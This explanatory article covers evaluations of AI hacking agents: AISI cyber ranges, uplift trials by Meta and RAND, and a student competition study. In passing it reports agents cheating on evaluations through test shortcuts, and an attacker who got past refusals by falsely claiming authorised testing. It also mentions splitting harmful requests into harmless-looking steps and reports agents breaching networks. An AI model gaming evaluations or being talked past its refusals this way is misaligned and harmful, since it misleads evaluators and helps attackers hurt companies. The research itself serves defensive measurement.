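# What AI Hacking Agents Achieve Alone and How Much AI Adds to Human Attackers

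## What a score for the AI alone measures and what uplift measures

AI hacking agents are programs, built around a large language model, that run commands on a computer, read the results and choose the next command without human input. Researchers measure them in two ways. The autonomous score is the share of hacking tasks an agent completes with no help beyond the starting instructions. Uplift is the difference between the results of people who attempt the tasks with the AI and those of similar people who work without it. An AI can score high alone and add almost nothing to a skilled attacker's results, or fail every task alone and still help a beginner. The two measures are easy to confuse, and people use both in arguments about how much a new model helps criminals and hostile states.

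Much of the public evidence on how well AI hacks on its own comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the government's science and technology department. AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning chatbots, then with short exercises, and now by putting agents into simulated company networks.

### Short exercises, and the settings behind a score

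A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is an exercise in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The solver either has the flag or does not, so marking is easy. AISI's suite holds 96 short tasks of this general kind. They cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts these by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security (a data analyst might manage them), 25 need roughly one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten.

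Models have quickly advanced through most of these difficulty levels. Before April 2025, no model could complete expert-level tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at these tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

That percentage is an average over repeated attempts, usually five per task, because a language model does not act the same way every time. The chance that the model solves a task at least once can be much higher. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An attacker who can make all five attempts has that 83% chance, but if the target locks down after the first failure, the chance is only 30%.

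The score also depends on the token budget. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so a cap on tokens is in effect a cap on how long the agent may keep working. AISI has run its short tasks with caps of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt, and its simulated networks with a cap of 100 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, reports that performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, so that each tenfold increase brought roughly the same further progress, with no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. The operator has to pay for the extra tokens but needs no particular technical skill to use them, so even a novice can get these gains.

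A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model may lose track of what it has already tried in a plain scaffold but carry on in a better one. Low budgets and plain scaffolds both make a score too low. Cheating can make it too high, because an agent that reaches a flag through a shortcut in the test set-up gets the same point as one that does the hacking. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

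### Time horizons

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks were, so a time horizon expresses a model's score as a task length. AISI assigns each task in its suite the time a human expert would need, looks at how the model's success rate varies with that time, and estimates the task length at which the model still succeeds at a chosen rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a rate of 80% and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. This means that, on tasks similar to those in the suite, AISI expects the model to succeed at 80% of those that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes.

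In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above either trend, and by that point the suite's tasks were too short to measure such models well. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token cap. Without the cap, models fail so rarely that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, so it keeps the cap low and the scaffold simple, even though this understates what the models can do. The task lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

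A time horizon is expressed in human time, but it doesn't measure how much labour the model saves. An expert who hands over a 16-minute task still has to describe it, check the result, and redo the task one time in five. Measuring the time saved would require testing experts working with the model, and AISI ran the model by itself.

### Cyber ranges

CTF challenges test one skill at a time. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on why the institute went beyond such challenges, Ghanem (2025) found them unrealistic, too simple for advanced systems and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. An attack on a company is a chain of steps, each depending on the one before, and may run across dozens of machines. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can attempt the whole chain.

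"The Last Ones", the AISI range with the longest run of published results, has 32 steps across four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must gain full control of it. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gave 14 hours, so the figure is rough.

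With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 reached 16. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the simulation, in three of ten attempts. Within weeks, a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its training finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. By the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the simulation, according to an AISI chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

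The share of steps an agent completes can differ from the share of the work it completes. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that those steps account for about 6 of the 14 expert hours, or 43%, because the remaining steps were slower. An agent that gets stuck partway through a chain is also not tested on the later steps. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint failed on "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed that range in three of ten attempts. AISI notes that a run can stall because the agent lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it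 can't keep a long plan going, and the stall alone doesn't show which. The difference matters for uplift, because a person with modest skills may well be able to keep a plan going.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results on a harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. The designers of The Last Ones planted its vulnerabilities and knew the way through, but Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate domains of trust. It has single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and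 endpoint protection (software that blocks malicious activity on individual machines). The agent started with a network connection and no login credentials, and had to recover the stored password hash of the research domain's administrator.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and a twelfth stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although it had come close to finishing The Last Ones, so a score means little without a description of the target.

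Several conditions made the task easier than AISI intended or than a real attack would be. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, states that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the refusals and filters that limit what a released model will do. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, so the test was closer to moving through a network after a break-in than to breaking in from outside. AISI had also disabled one of Windows' built-in protections for stored credentials, for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

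The most important thing missing from all these ranges is a defender. In The Last Ones, nobody watches the network, there is no defensive software, and an agent is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy adds automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI investigates alerts or disconnects compromised machines, so an agent can work undisturbed for 42 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, helped to review the design of Zero Energy. Its Peter Haigh wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Still, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*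 (2026), the NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, though probably in ways that an alert defender would detect.

The lack of defenders makes the agent look more capable than it is. AISI also said that better scaffolding, a bigger budget, or a human to steer the agent would have improved its results. As Help Net Security points out, AISI did not measure how much that human would have gained from the agent.

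### Three results and the differences between them

To say anything about people, a study needs up to three results on the same tasks. Let H be the result of a person alone, A the result of the AI alone, and T the result of the person with the AI. Three differences then have names:

- uplift = T − H
- human–AI synergy = T − max(H, A)
- user elicitation gap = A − T

Uplift is how much better a person does with the AI than without it. Synergy is how much better the person and the AI do together than whichever of them does better alone. The user elicitation gap is how much worse a person using the AI does than the same AI working alone, so it is negative when the person using the AI does better.

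The quantities hang together:

T − H = (A − H) − (A − T)

Uplift is the AI's lead over the person minus the user elicitation gap. An autonomous score gives only A, so anyone who infers uplift from it is making assumptions about what the person could do without the AI and how much of the AI's ability the person can draw out. A developer may have to make this inference when deciding whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. Synergy is the negative of the elicitation gap when the AI is stronger than the person, and it equals uplift when the person is stronger.

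The distinction between uplift (people with AI do better than people alone) and synergy (they do better than either people or AI alone) comes from general research on human–AI teams. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by about 0.23. Synergy was positive on average where people outperformed the AI and negative where the AI outperformed people. The experiments predate the common use of agents that run commands for hours, so these figures should not be applied to hacking, but the finding that uplift and synergy can have opposite signs still holds there.

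H is the easiest term for studies to get wrong. An attacker without AI still has a search engine, published accounts of past attacks, vulnerability scanners and ready-made exploitation software, so the control group, the participants who work without AI, must have them too. Otherwise T − H counts everything a web search would have supplied as the AI's contribution. This error is probably largest for novices, who depend most on being told what to do. Both groups also need the same time limit and comparable members. Studies usually make the groups comparable by assigning people at random, as RAND, the American research organisation, did in its trial of AI help in hacking.

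The two results also need matching conditions to be comparable. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access and with safeguards disabled, whereas a volunteer with an ordinary subscription has internet access and encounters refusals. Subtracting one result from the other would therefore mix the effect of the user's mistakes with the effect of the safeguards.

Uplift also depends on whether one measures successes, time or cost. For time and cost, lower is better, so the saving is H − T. An attacker can use the saved time to attack more targets. Someone who needs 20 hours per network gets through two in a 40-hour week, or four if the AI halves the work, even if all four are networks they could have broken into without it. Elapsed time can also differ from labour. A run that lasts 15 hours while its operator sleeps may be no faster than a skilled person, but it takes very little of the operator's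 time.

### An invented example with ten challenges

Suppose a novice and an expert each attempt ten CTF challenges, with and without an AI that solves six of them alone. The novice solves one without the AI and four with it. The expert solves eight either way but finishes in half the time with the AI. A weaker AI that solves none of the ten alone still raises the novice's score from one to three.

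| | H | A | T | Uplift | Synergy | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, stronger AI | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Expert, stronger AI | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Novice, weaker AI | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −3 |

The novice with the stronger AI solves three more challenges than they would alone, so the pairing succeeds when judged by uplift. It fails when judged by synergy, because the novice would have gained five by handing the whole set to the AI, but instead got in its way or never asked it for the right thing.

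The expert's uplift in successes is zero, but a study that timed the participants would report that the expert worked twice as fast with the AI. Whether the expert could have solved more than eight depends on which challenges the AI solves, and the totals don't record that. The expert solves eight of the ten challenges and the AI solves six, so at least four must be solved by both. If they share only four, the AI solves both of the challenges that defeat the expert, and together they could solve all ten by dividing the work perfectly. If the expert already solves all six of the AI's challenges, the AI's finished solutions add nothing to the expert's total.

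The stronger AI captures six flags on its own and the weaker one captures none, but the novice's uplift is three flags with the stronger AI and two with the weaker. Only a complete solution earns a flag, so an AI that gets four of five steps right on every challenge scores zero alone. A novice who uses that AI and can supply the fifth step on two challenges gets two flags.

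## A randomised trial of AI help in hacking, and an agent run on the same challenges

In 2024 Meta tested whether Llama 3 405B, its largest new language model, made people better at breaking into computers. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 62 Meta employees, half of them experts and half novices. Two years later RAND published a bigger trial, which AISI had commissioned, with newer models and a separate control group. Neither study found a clear gain in completed attacks. Within a month of publishing its trial, though, RAND reported that an AI agent had solved all the trial's challenges with almost no human help, and concluded that novices could now do the same.

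### Meta's volunteers and Llama 3

Meta classed volunteers as experts based on their professional experience of attacking systems, practice in CTFs that involve taking over a whole machine, and certificates in practical hacking. Everyone else counted as a novice, whatever their job. All the volunteers could use a Linux terminal, so the novices were technical employees of a large software company who had not specialised in attack.

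Each volunteer attacked two practice machines on Hack The Box, an online service that hosts deliberately vulnerable computers. They had an hour for each machine, with a search engine for the first and both a search engine and Llama 3 for the second. The model was an unmoderated chatbot with no connection to the machines, so volunteers had to copy its suggestions into a terminal and paste the results back. An attack had four phases: finding out which services the machine was running, identifying a weakness, using it to run commands as an ordinary user, and gaining root access (full control). Volunteers timed themselves, and a reviewer then checked their terminal records and removed any phase they had not completed.

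Novices completed 32 phases in the hour without the model and 39 in the hour with it, a rise of 22%. The 31 novices could have completed 124 phases in each hour, four per person, so their completion rate rose from about 26% to 31%. No novice completed all four phases in either hour. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model than without it.

Wan and colleagues tested whether the model changed how quickly people got through the phases. The p-values were 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts, both above the 0.05 cutoff researchers usually use for statistical significance. If the model made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least as large as the novices' about a third of the time.

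The main weakness of the design is that everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. A larger sample would not have fixed this. The researchers did randomise which machine each person attacked first, so an easier machine could not favour one condition. Practice from the first hour may have improved the results with the model, and time pressure may have worsened them, because some sessions overran into people's meetings. One volunteer said they had worked more slowly because they let the chatbot finish its long answers for the benefit of the observers.

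The volunteers thought the model helped them more than their results showed. Of the 31 novices, 22 said it had helped them learn faster or more efficiently, and 22 said it had reduced their mental effort. But those who saved time with the model were barely more likely than the others to say it had helped, with correlations below 0.2. An uplift study that only asked people how useful the AI was would have reached a different conclusion from one that checked their terminal records.

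Wan and colleagues also ran the model alone, as an agent that could issue up to 100 rounds of commands against a Windows server. It found open ports and running services but failed to exploit them, even though its instructions included five leaked logins, one of which worked. A model this weak would probably not enable a novice to complete an attack. But the agent's target was a different machine from the volunteers', so the study measures H and T on one set of tasks and A on another, and its results can't be used to calculate an elicitation gap.

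### The RAND trial

RAND avoided the problem of order by comparing separate groups of people. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had access to AI and half worked without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

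AISI wanted to know about attackers below expert level, so the trial had no expert group like Meta's. RAND sorted participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Some of the people Meta called novices might well have been placed in RAND's technical tier, so it is risky to compare the two studies' novice results.

The tasks were three attack chains, each made up of a series of questions, covering network operations, operating system exploitation, and vulnerability discovery and exploitation. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND's account of its later agent runs (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours to work on the challenges. That is much longer than the one hour in Meta's study, and it gave participants who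 started with no knowledge time to learn something.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate among novices was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it. Among technical participants, it was 5 points higher. RAND says its uplift estimates for completing whole chains are generally not statistically significant, and it treats the larger difference among novices as only limited evidence that AI narrows the gap between skill levels.

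Among those who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it (55% less time), and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it (29% less time). These differences were not statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because only people who finish have a finishing time. If AI helps weaker novices finish, they will probably be among the slower finishers, and including their times will understate how much AI sped up those who could have finished without it.

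Safeguards lowered the participants' results by an unknown amount. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those, a fifth of the whole AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. RAND says this made them less efficient. The trial therefore measured the uplift for ordinary users of commercial chatbots, which may be lower than for someone who knows how to get round refusals. One way is to split a harmful project into steps that each look harmless. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of eight attack tasks to test whether models will help with such steps. Meta's chatbot was unmoderated and still added little, so a weak model can explain a small uplift even without safeguards. RAND's models were much stronger, so refusals are a more plausible explanation for a small uplift in its trial.

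### What an insignificant result can mean

A statistically insignificant result may mean that AI did not help, or that the trial was too small to show that it did. Which is more plausible depends on how much two groups' completion rates can differ by chance. Splitting 157 people evenly by tier and by access to AI gives about 39 per group. We can get a fair idea of the trial's precision by assuming, for illustration, that each group has 40 people and that about half of them complete the easiest chain.

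For two groups of n people with a completion rate near r, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is approximately

1.96 × √(2r(1 − r)/n)

With r at 0.5 and n at 40, the margin is 22 percentage points either way. An observed gain of 18 points then has a 95% interval from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes gains large enough to be worrying. The margin is widest when about half of people succeed. If 10% of novices finished without AI and 28% with it, the margin would shrink to about 17 points and the result would be borderline significant.

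The same arithmetic gives the chance that a trial of this size would detect a real effect, and how large a trial would need to be to detect one reliably. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power, and often aim for 80%.

| True gain in completion rate | Chance of a significant result with 40 per group | People per group needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 15% | 390 |
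| 18 points | 36% | 120 |
| 31 points | 79% | 41 |

If AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 points, a trial with 40 people per group would fail to detect it almost two times in three. Raising the power to 80% would take about 120 people in each of the four groups, or 480 people for up to eight hours each. Pooling the two tiers would put 80 people on each side and reduce the margin of error to about 15 points, but the average of the two gains is only 11.5 points.

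It is even harder to show that novices gained more than technical participants. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, a difference of 13 points. The margin of error on that difference is about 31 points, because it depends on four noisy completion rates instead of two. The trial is therefore compatible with AI helping novices much more than technical participants, and with the reverse.

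The margin of error is much narrower for the harder chains, because nearly everyone in both groups failed them. If none of 40 people in a group completed a chain, a true completion rate above about 7% would be unlikely. RAND's results are therefore quite good evidence that 2025 chatbots could not get people of this skill through the harder chains in eight hours. They are poor evidence about anything short of completion, since people who got stuck at the first question and people who got stuck at the last would both count as failures.

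A biology trial of nearly the same size had a similar result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 novices who attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those without them (p = 0.759). If the groups were about equal in size, each rate represents only four or five people.

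Researchers can get more information from each participant by recording how many steps they complete, as Meta did with its phases, though a few extra steps may not help an attacker who still fails to get in. They can also combine trials if the trials use the same tasks. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems of running uplift studies, and the solutions they document include standardised task libraries. RAND also recommends standard benchmarks for uplift in hacking. Three teams that each recruited 40 novices per group for the same chains would together reach the table's 120 per group.

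### Onboarding and execution

The novices in the RAND trial gained mostly on the first questions of the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Execution uplift would instead make them better at every task along the chain.

The distinction helps to explain why a gain might appear on an easy chain and disappear on a hard one. Suppose a chain has five independent steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of getting past the first and an 80% chance at each of the other four. The chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%. An AI that helps only with the first step, raising the chance of passing it to 90%, increases the chance of finishing to about 37%. On a harder chain, where the novice has only a 20% chance at each of the last four steps, the same help raises the chance of finishing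 from 0.08% to 0.14%, a difference too small to detect in a trial of any practical size. To make a difference on the hard chain, an AI has to help with the later steps. Raising the chance at each of them from 20% to 80% would increase the chance of finishing from 0.08% to about 20%, even with no help on the first step.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what RAND saw, with a sizeable but uncertain gain for novices on the easiest chain and almost no completions on the others. Meta's results look a little similar. Its novices with and without the model differed most visibly in the second phase, identifying a weakness, but that difference was not statistically significant either. No novice gained root access.

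Comparing the novices who reach the later questions with and without AI would make AI look less helpful there than it is. Those who get that far without AI are the abler or more stubborn ones, whereas AI also gets some weaker novices through. A cleaner test would start everyone in the middle of a chain, with the earlier steps already done, and randomise access to AI from there.

Such a test would also follow RAND's recommendation that researchers focus on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little extra help would quickly lead to more successful attacks. In the hard chain above, all four later steps are bottlenecks, and helping with only one is not enough. If instead one step had a 20% success rate and the rest had 90%, helping with that step alone could more than quadruple the completion rate.

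Onboarding uplift could matter outside the laboratory even if it rarely leads to a finished attack in eight hours. An attacker who would have given up after an hour may keep going for weeks. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers, and AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers. The trial can't show how long the extra motivation lasts, because its participants had a fixed period and presumably less at stake than a criminal would.

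### Claude Code on the same challenges

All of the models named in the trial came out in 2025, and much better ones were available by the time RAND published its results in May 2026. Sperisen and colleagues later ran Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, on the same challenges for RAND, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in less than an hour, and model usage cost less than $20 for the whole set.

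The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. They monitored the agent but say they intervened only minimally, to get past processes that had hung. On the harder chains, the agent did in under an hour, with almost no help, what nearly every participant, including those with a chatbot, had failed to do in eight hours.

In one unusual run, a model found and used the progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a sign that agents could exploit systems that someone else has already broken into and the owner has only partly repaired. Because the target was not in its original state, the run's time and cost are weaker evidence of what the model could have done from a fresh start.

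Solving each challenge at least once is also a weaker result than solving it on every attempt. At these prices, both a researcher and a novice can afford to try again after a failure, but the novice might conclude from the first failure that the agent doesn't work.

### Whether novices can now do this

RAND concludes from these runs that people with no hacking expertise can now solve all of the challenges in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code. It also says it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. But researchers ran the agent in these tests, and no group of novices tried the challenges with it.

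Of the three results defined earlier, the trial measured H and T for people with 2025 chatbots, and the later runs measured A for a 2026 agent. RAND's conclusion is about T for novices with the 2026 agent, which nobody has measured on these challenges. On the harder chains, H is close to zero and A is close to complete success, so a novice's uplift would be nearly 100 points minus the user elicitation gap. RAND would be right if novices lost only a tenth of what the agent can do, but if they lost nine tenths, the agent would help them only modestly.

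There are good reasons to expect a small gap. A novice could have written the prompts. The agent runs its own commands and reads its own error messages, so the user no longer has to copy text between two windows and guess which parts matter. Installing Claude Code may put some people off, but Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with that. Handing over the whole job also leaves fewer points at which a user's lack of skill can hurt the result.

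RAND's researchers wrote their prompts without technical terms, but they knew more than a novice would. They knew the challenges and had already run a trial on them. They could recognise a hung process, and they knew that a solution existed, so they had no reason to give up or send the agent in a new direction. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied a competition where the models stayed fixed and found that novices who handed over tasks with poor prompts ran into errors and failures. Refusals could also widen the gap between novices and the researchers, because half of the people with AI in RAND's trial had met them, and a novice may not know how to rephrase a request so that it looks legitimate.

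It is also hard to say what made the difference between the trial and the later runs, because the later runs used newer models, an agent instead of a chatbot, and researchers instead of the trial's participants. RAND could help separate these causes without recruiting anyone by running the 2025 models on the same challenges in Claude Code or a similar scaffold. If the 2025 models also solved everything, the trial's participants had access to models that could solve the challenges but couldn't make use of that ability through a chat window. If the 2025 models failed, the newer models account for much of the change. AISI's results on The Last Ones suggest that better models matter a great deal, since newer ones got much further with the same token budget.

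A small trial with novices would settle the main question. The gains in the earlier trial were hard to detect because they were small compared with chance variation. If RAND is right, the effect on the harder chains is very large. With ten novices using the agent and ten using a search engine, true completion rates of 90% and 10% would nearly always produce a significant difference. A trial of that size would also show where novices go wrong, which matters if those using the agent have a completion rate of only 40% despite its perfect score when run alone.

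Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes real attacks by someone who copied Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion and passed the attacker's files to researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions. The attacker gave Claude vague orders such as "recon this" and let it look for weak points, write the exploits and collect the data. When it objected, he usually claimed that he was doing authorised testing or security research. The sessions document break-ins at at least 14 companies, but don't show that he made any money from them.

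This is better evidence than the RAND runs in one respect, because the person giving the orders seems to have really been unskilled. At one point he asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name. He attacked real companies, with whatever defences they had, and got into at least 14 of them.

But a single case has no control group, and this attacker was in the habit of taking over other people's Claude installations, so he may have been able to do some of this without AI. The 14 successes also don't give a success rate without the number of companies he tried and failed to enter. OALABS could study him only because he had been careless, and someone more careful with the same tools would have left less to find. The case makes it hard to argue that a novice with an agent can't break into a company, but it doesn't show how many novices could, or how many more could than before.

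Anthropic has data on far more people, from 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared their methods with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the least skilled people used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The difference would probably be much bigger if people had to carry out every technique themselves, so the figures are consistent with AI supplying skills that its users lack. They don't show how many of the techniques worked, or how many the same people would have managed without AI.

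Anthropic also found that an account's level of risk did not depend on whether its owner used Claude Code, a chat window or a direct connection to the model. This doesn't show that the change from chatbot to agent matters less than RAND's results imply, because the users chose their own interfaces. The more capable attackers may have got what they needed from a chat window while the less capable ones relied on the agent. Separating the effect of the interface from the attacker's skill would require a trial that assigned people to one interface or the other.

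### Adding a defender

RAND's challenges, like most CTFs, have no defender. Sperisen and colleagues think such tests are close to saturation, the point at which the best models solve every challenge and their scores no longer differ. They call for tests with active defenders, who can detect and counter an attack. They also note that AI may be helping defenders, and that a test of attackers alone doesn't measure this.

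Testing without a defender could bias the measured uplift in either direction. A novice who hands the whole attack to an agent may not realise that it has set off an alarm, or know what to do about it, whereas a skilled attacker might stop, wait and try something quieter. A trial on undefended machines would then exaggerate what novices gain. But an agent that finishes in under an hour gives defenders far less time to respond than a slow attacker without AI does. In that case, a defender would hinder the control group more, and the uplift would be larger than on an undefended machine.

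Tests of this kind already exist as competitions. Anthropic points to the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams protect vulnerable networks against live attackers. To measure uplift, the organisers would have to give AI to a random subset of the attackers without telling the defenders which ones. To test whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, they would also have to vary the defenders' access, which makes four conditions instead of two.

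A trial with defenders would be expensive. RAND warns that tests with defenders are much more complex to build than passive ones, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Differences in skill would add chance variation to trials that already have too few participants. Having each team of defenders face attackers from both groups could limit this, because a strong team would then lower both groups' scores.

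## Students, their AI assistant and autonomous agents in one competition

RAND's later runs changed the model, the interface and the person giving instructions all at once. Researchers at IBM and the College of William & Mary tried to keep the models the same. They gave students an AI assistant during a live hacking competition in September 2025 and recorded the conversations. They also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, using the same three models. Their February 2026 paper, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, reports that the best agent would have finished ahead of all but one of the human teams.

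The competition, TribeCTF, drew just under 100 people, according to William & Mary's *Code, Crack, Conquer* (2025). They competed alone or in teams of up to four, from late Saturday morning until 2 p.m. Sunday. The study covers 17 challenges worth a total of 7,700 points. The challenges were new, so neither the students nor the models could have seen published solutions.

Forty-one people joined the study. Their assistant, CTFriend, was a website that worked much like an ordinary chatbot and offered three Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the older, weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. It had some hacking tools and reference material, but participants generally ran its suggested commands on their own computers and pasted the output back. They also submitted the flags themselves. The researchers collected 2,299 messages from 38 participants.

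In the terms defined earlier, the agents' results give A, the students' results give T, and A − T is the user elicitation gap. When both sides have the same models and the same challenges, differences in the models' knowledge can't explain the gap. That leaves the decisions about what to tell the model, what to try next, and when to abandon an idea. Students make these decisions in a chat window, while agents make them on their own.

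The models may not have been quite the same, though. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, dates the model's release to 29 September, the day after TribeCTF ended, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the “best coding model in the world”*. He had a preview version that weekend, so the students may also have had early access. If they didn't, the best agent used a newer model than they could have. But William & Mary notes that participants could also use any other AI platform, and the researchers' logs would not show this. The agents that used Opus 4.1, which had been available since August, are therefore the safer comparison.

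### What the agents scored

The researchers combined each model with four scaffolds, making 12 agents. Academics had built two of the scaffolds, the NYU agent and the Cybench agent, specifically for CTF challenges. The other two were Claude Code and a proprietary security agent. The proprietary agent had done well in a competition for AI agents, and its developers ran it for the study. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each agent solved.

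| Scaffold | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, enough for second place. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, the same as the third-place human team. The proprietary agent with Opus 4.1 scored 4,300 and would have come fifth, so the agents' lead over most teams doesn't depend on Sonnet 4.5. The published solve rates correspond to 43 human teams, which solved an average of 4.3 challenges each.

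The paper gives the winning agent's cost as both $95.32 and $96.32, and its average costs by category add up to almost exactly the lower figure. The researchers also report that the agent reached 4,900 points in roughly four hours, about a fifth of the time the humans had. But its average times by category add up to nearly 15 hours for all 17 challenges, so the four hours can't cover all of its work and may be when its score stopped rising. Claude Code's averages with Sonnet 4.5 add up to just under four hours and about $57 for all 17 challenges.

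Neither figure measures how much labour an agent would save, because the human times included eating and sleeping, while the agent times counted only work on challenges. The TribeCTF schedule also included a two-hour career fair, and the organisers invited people to enter a hackathon that ran alongside the competition.

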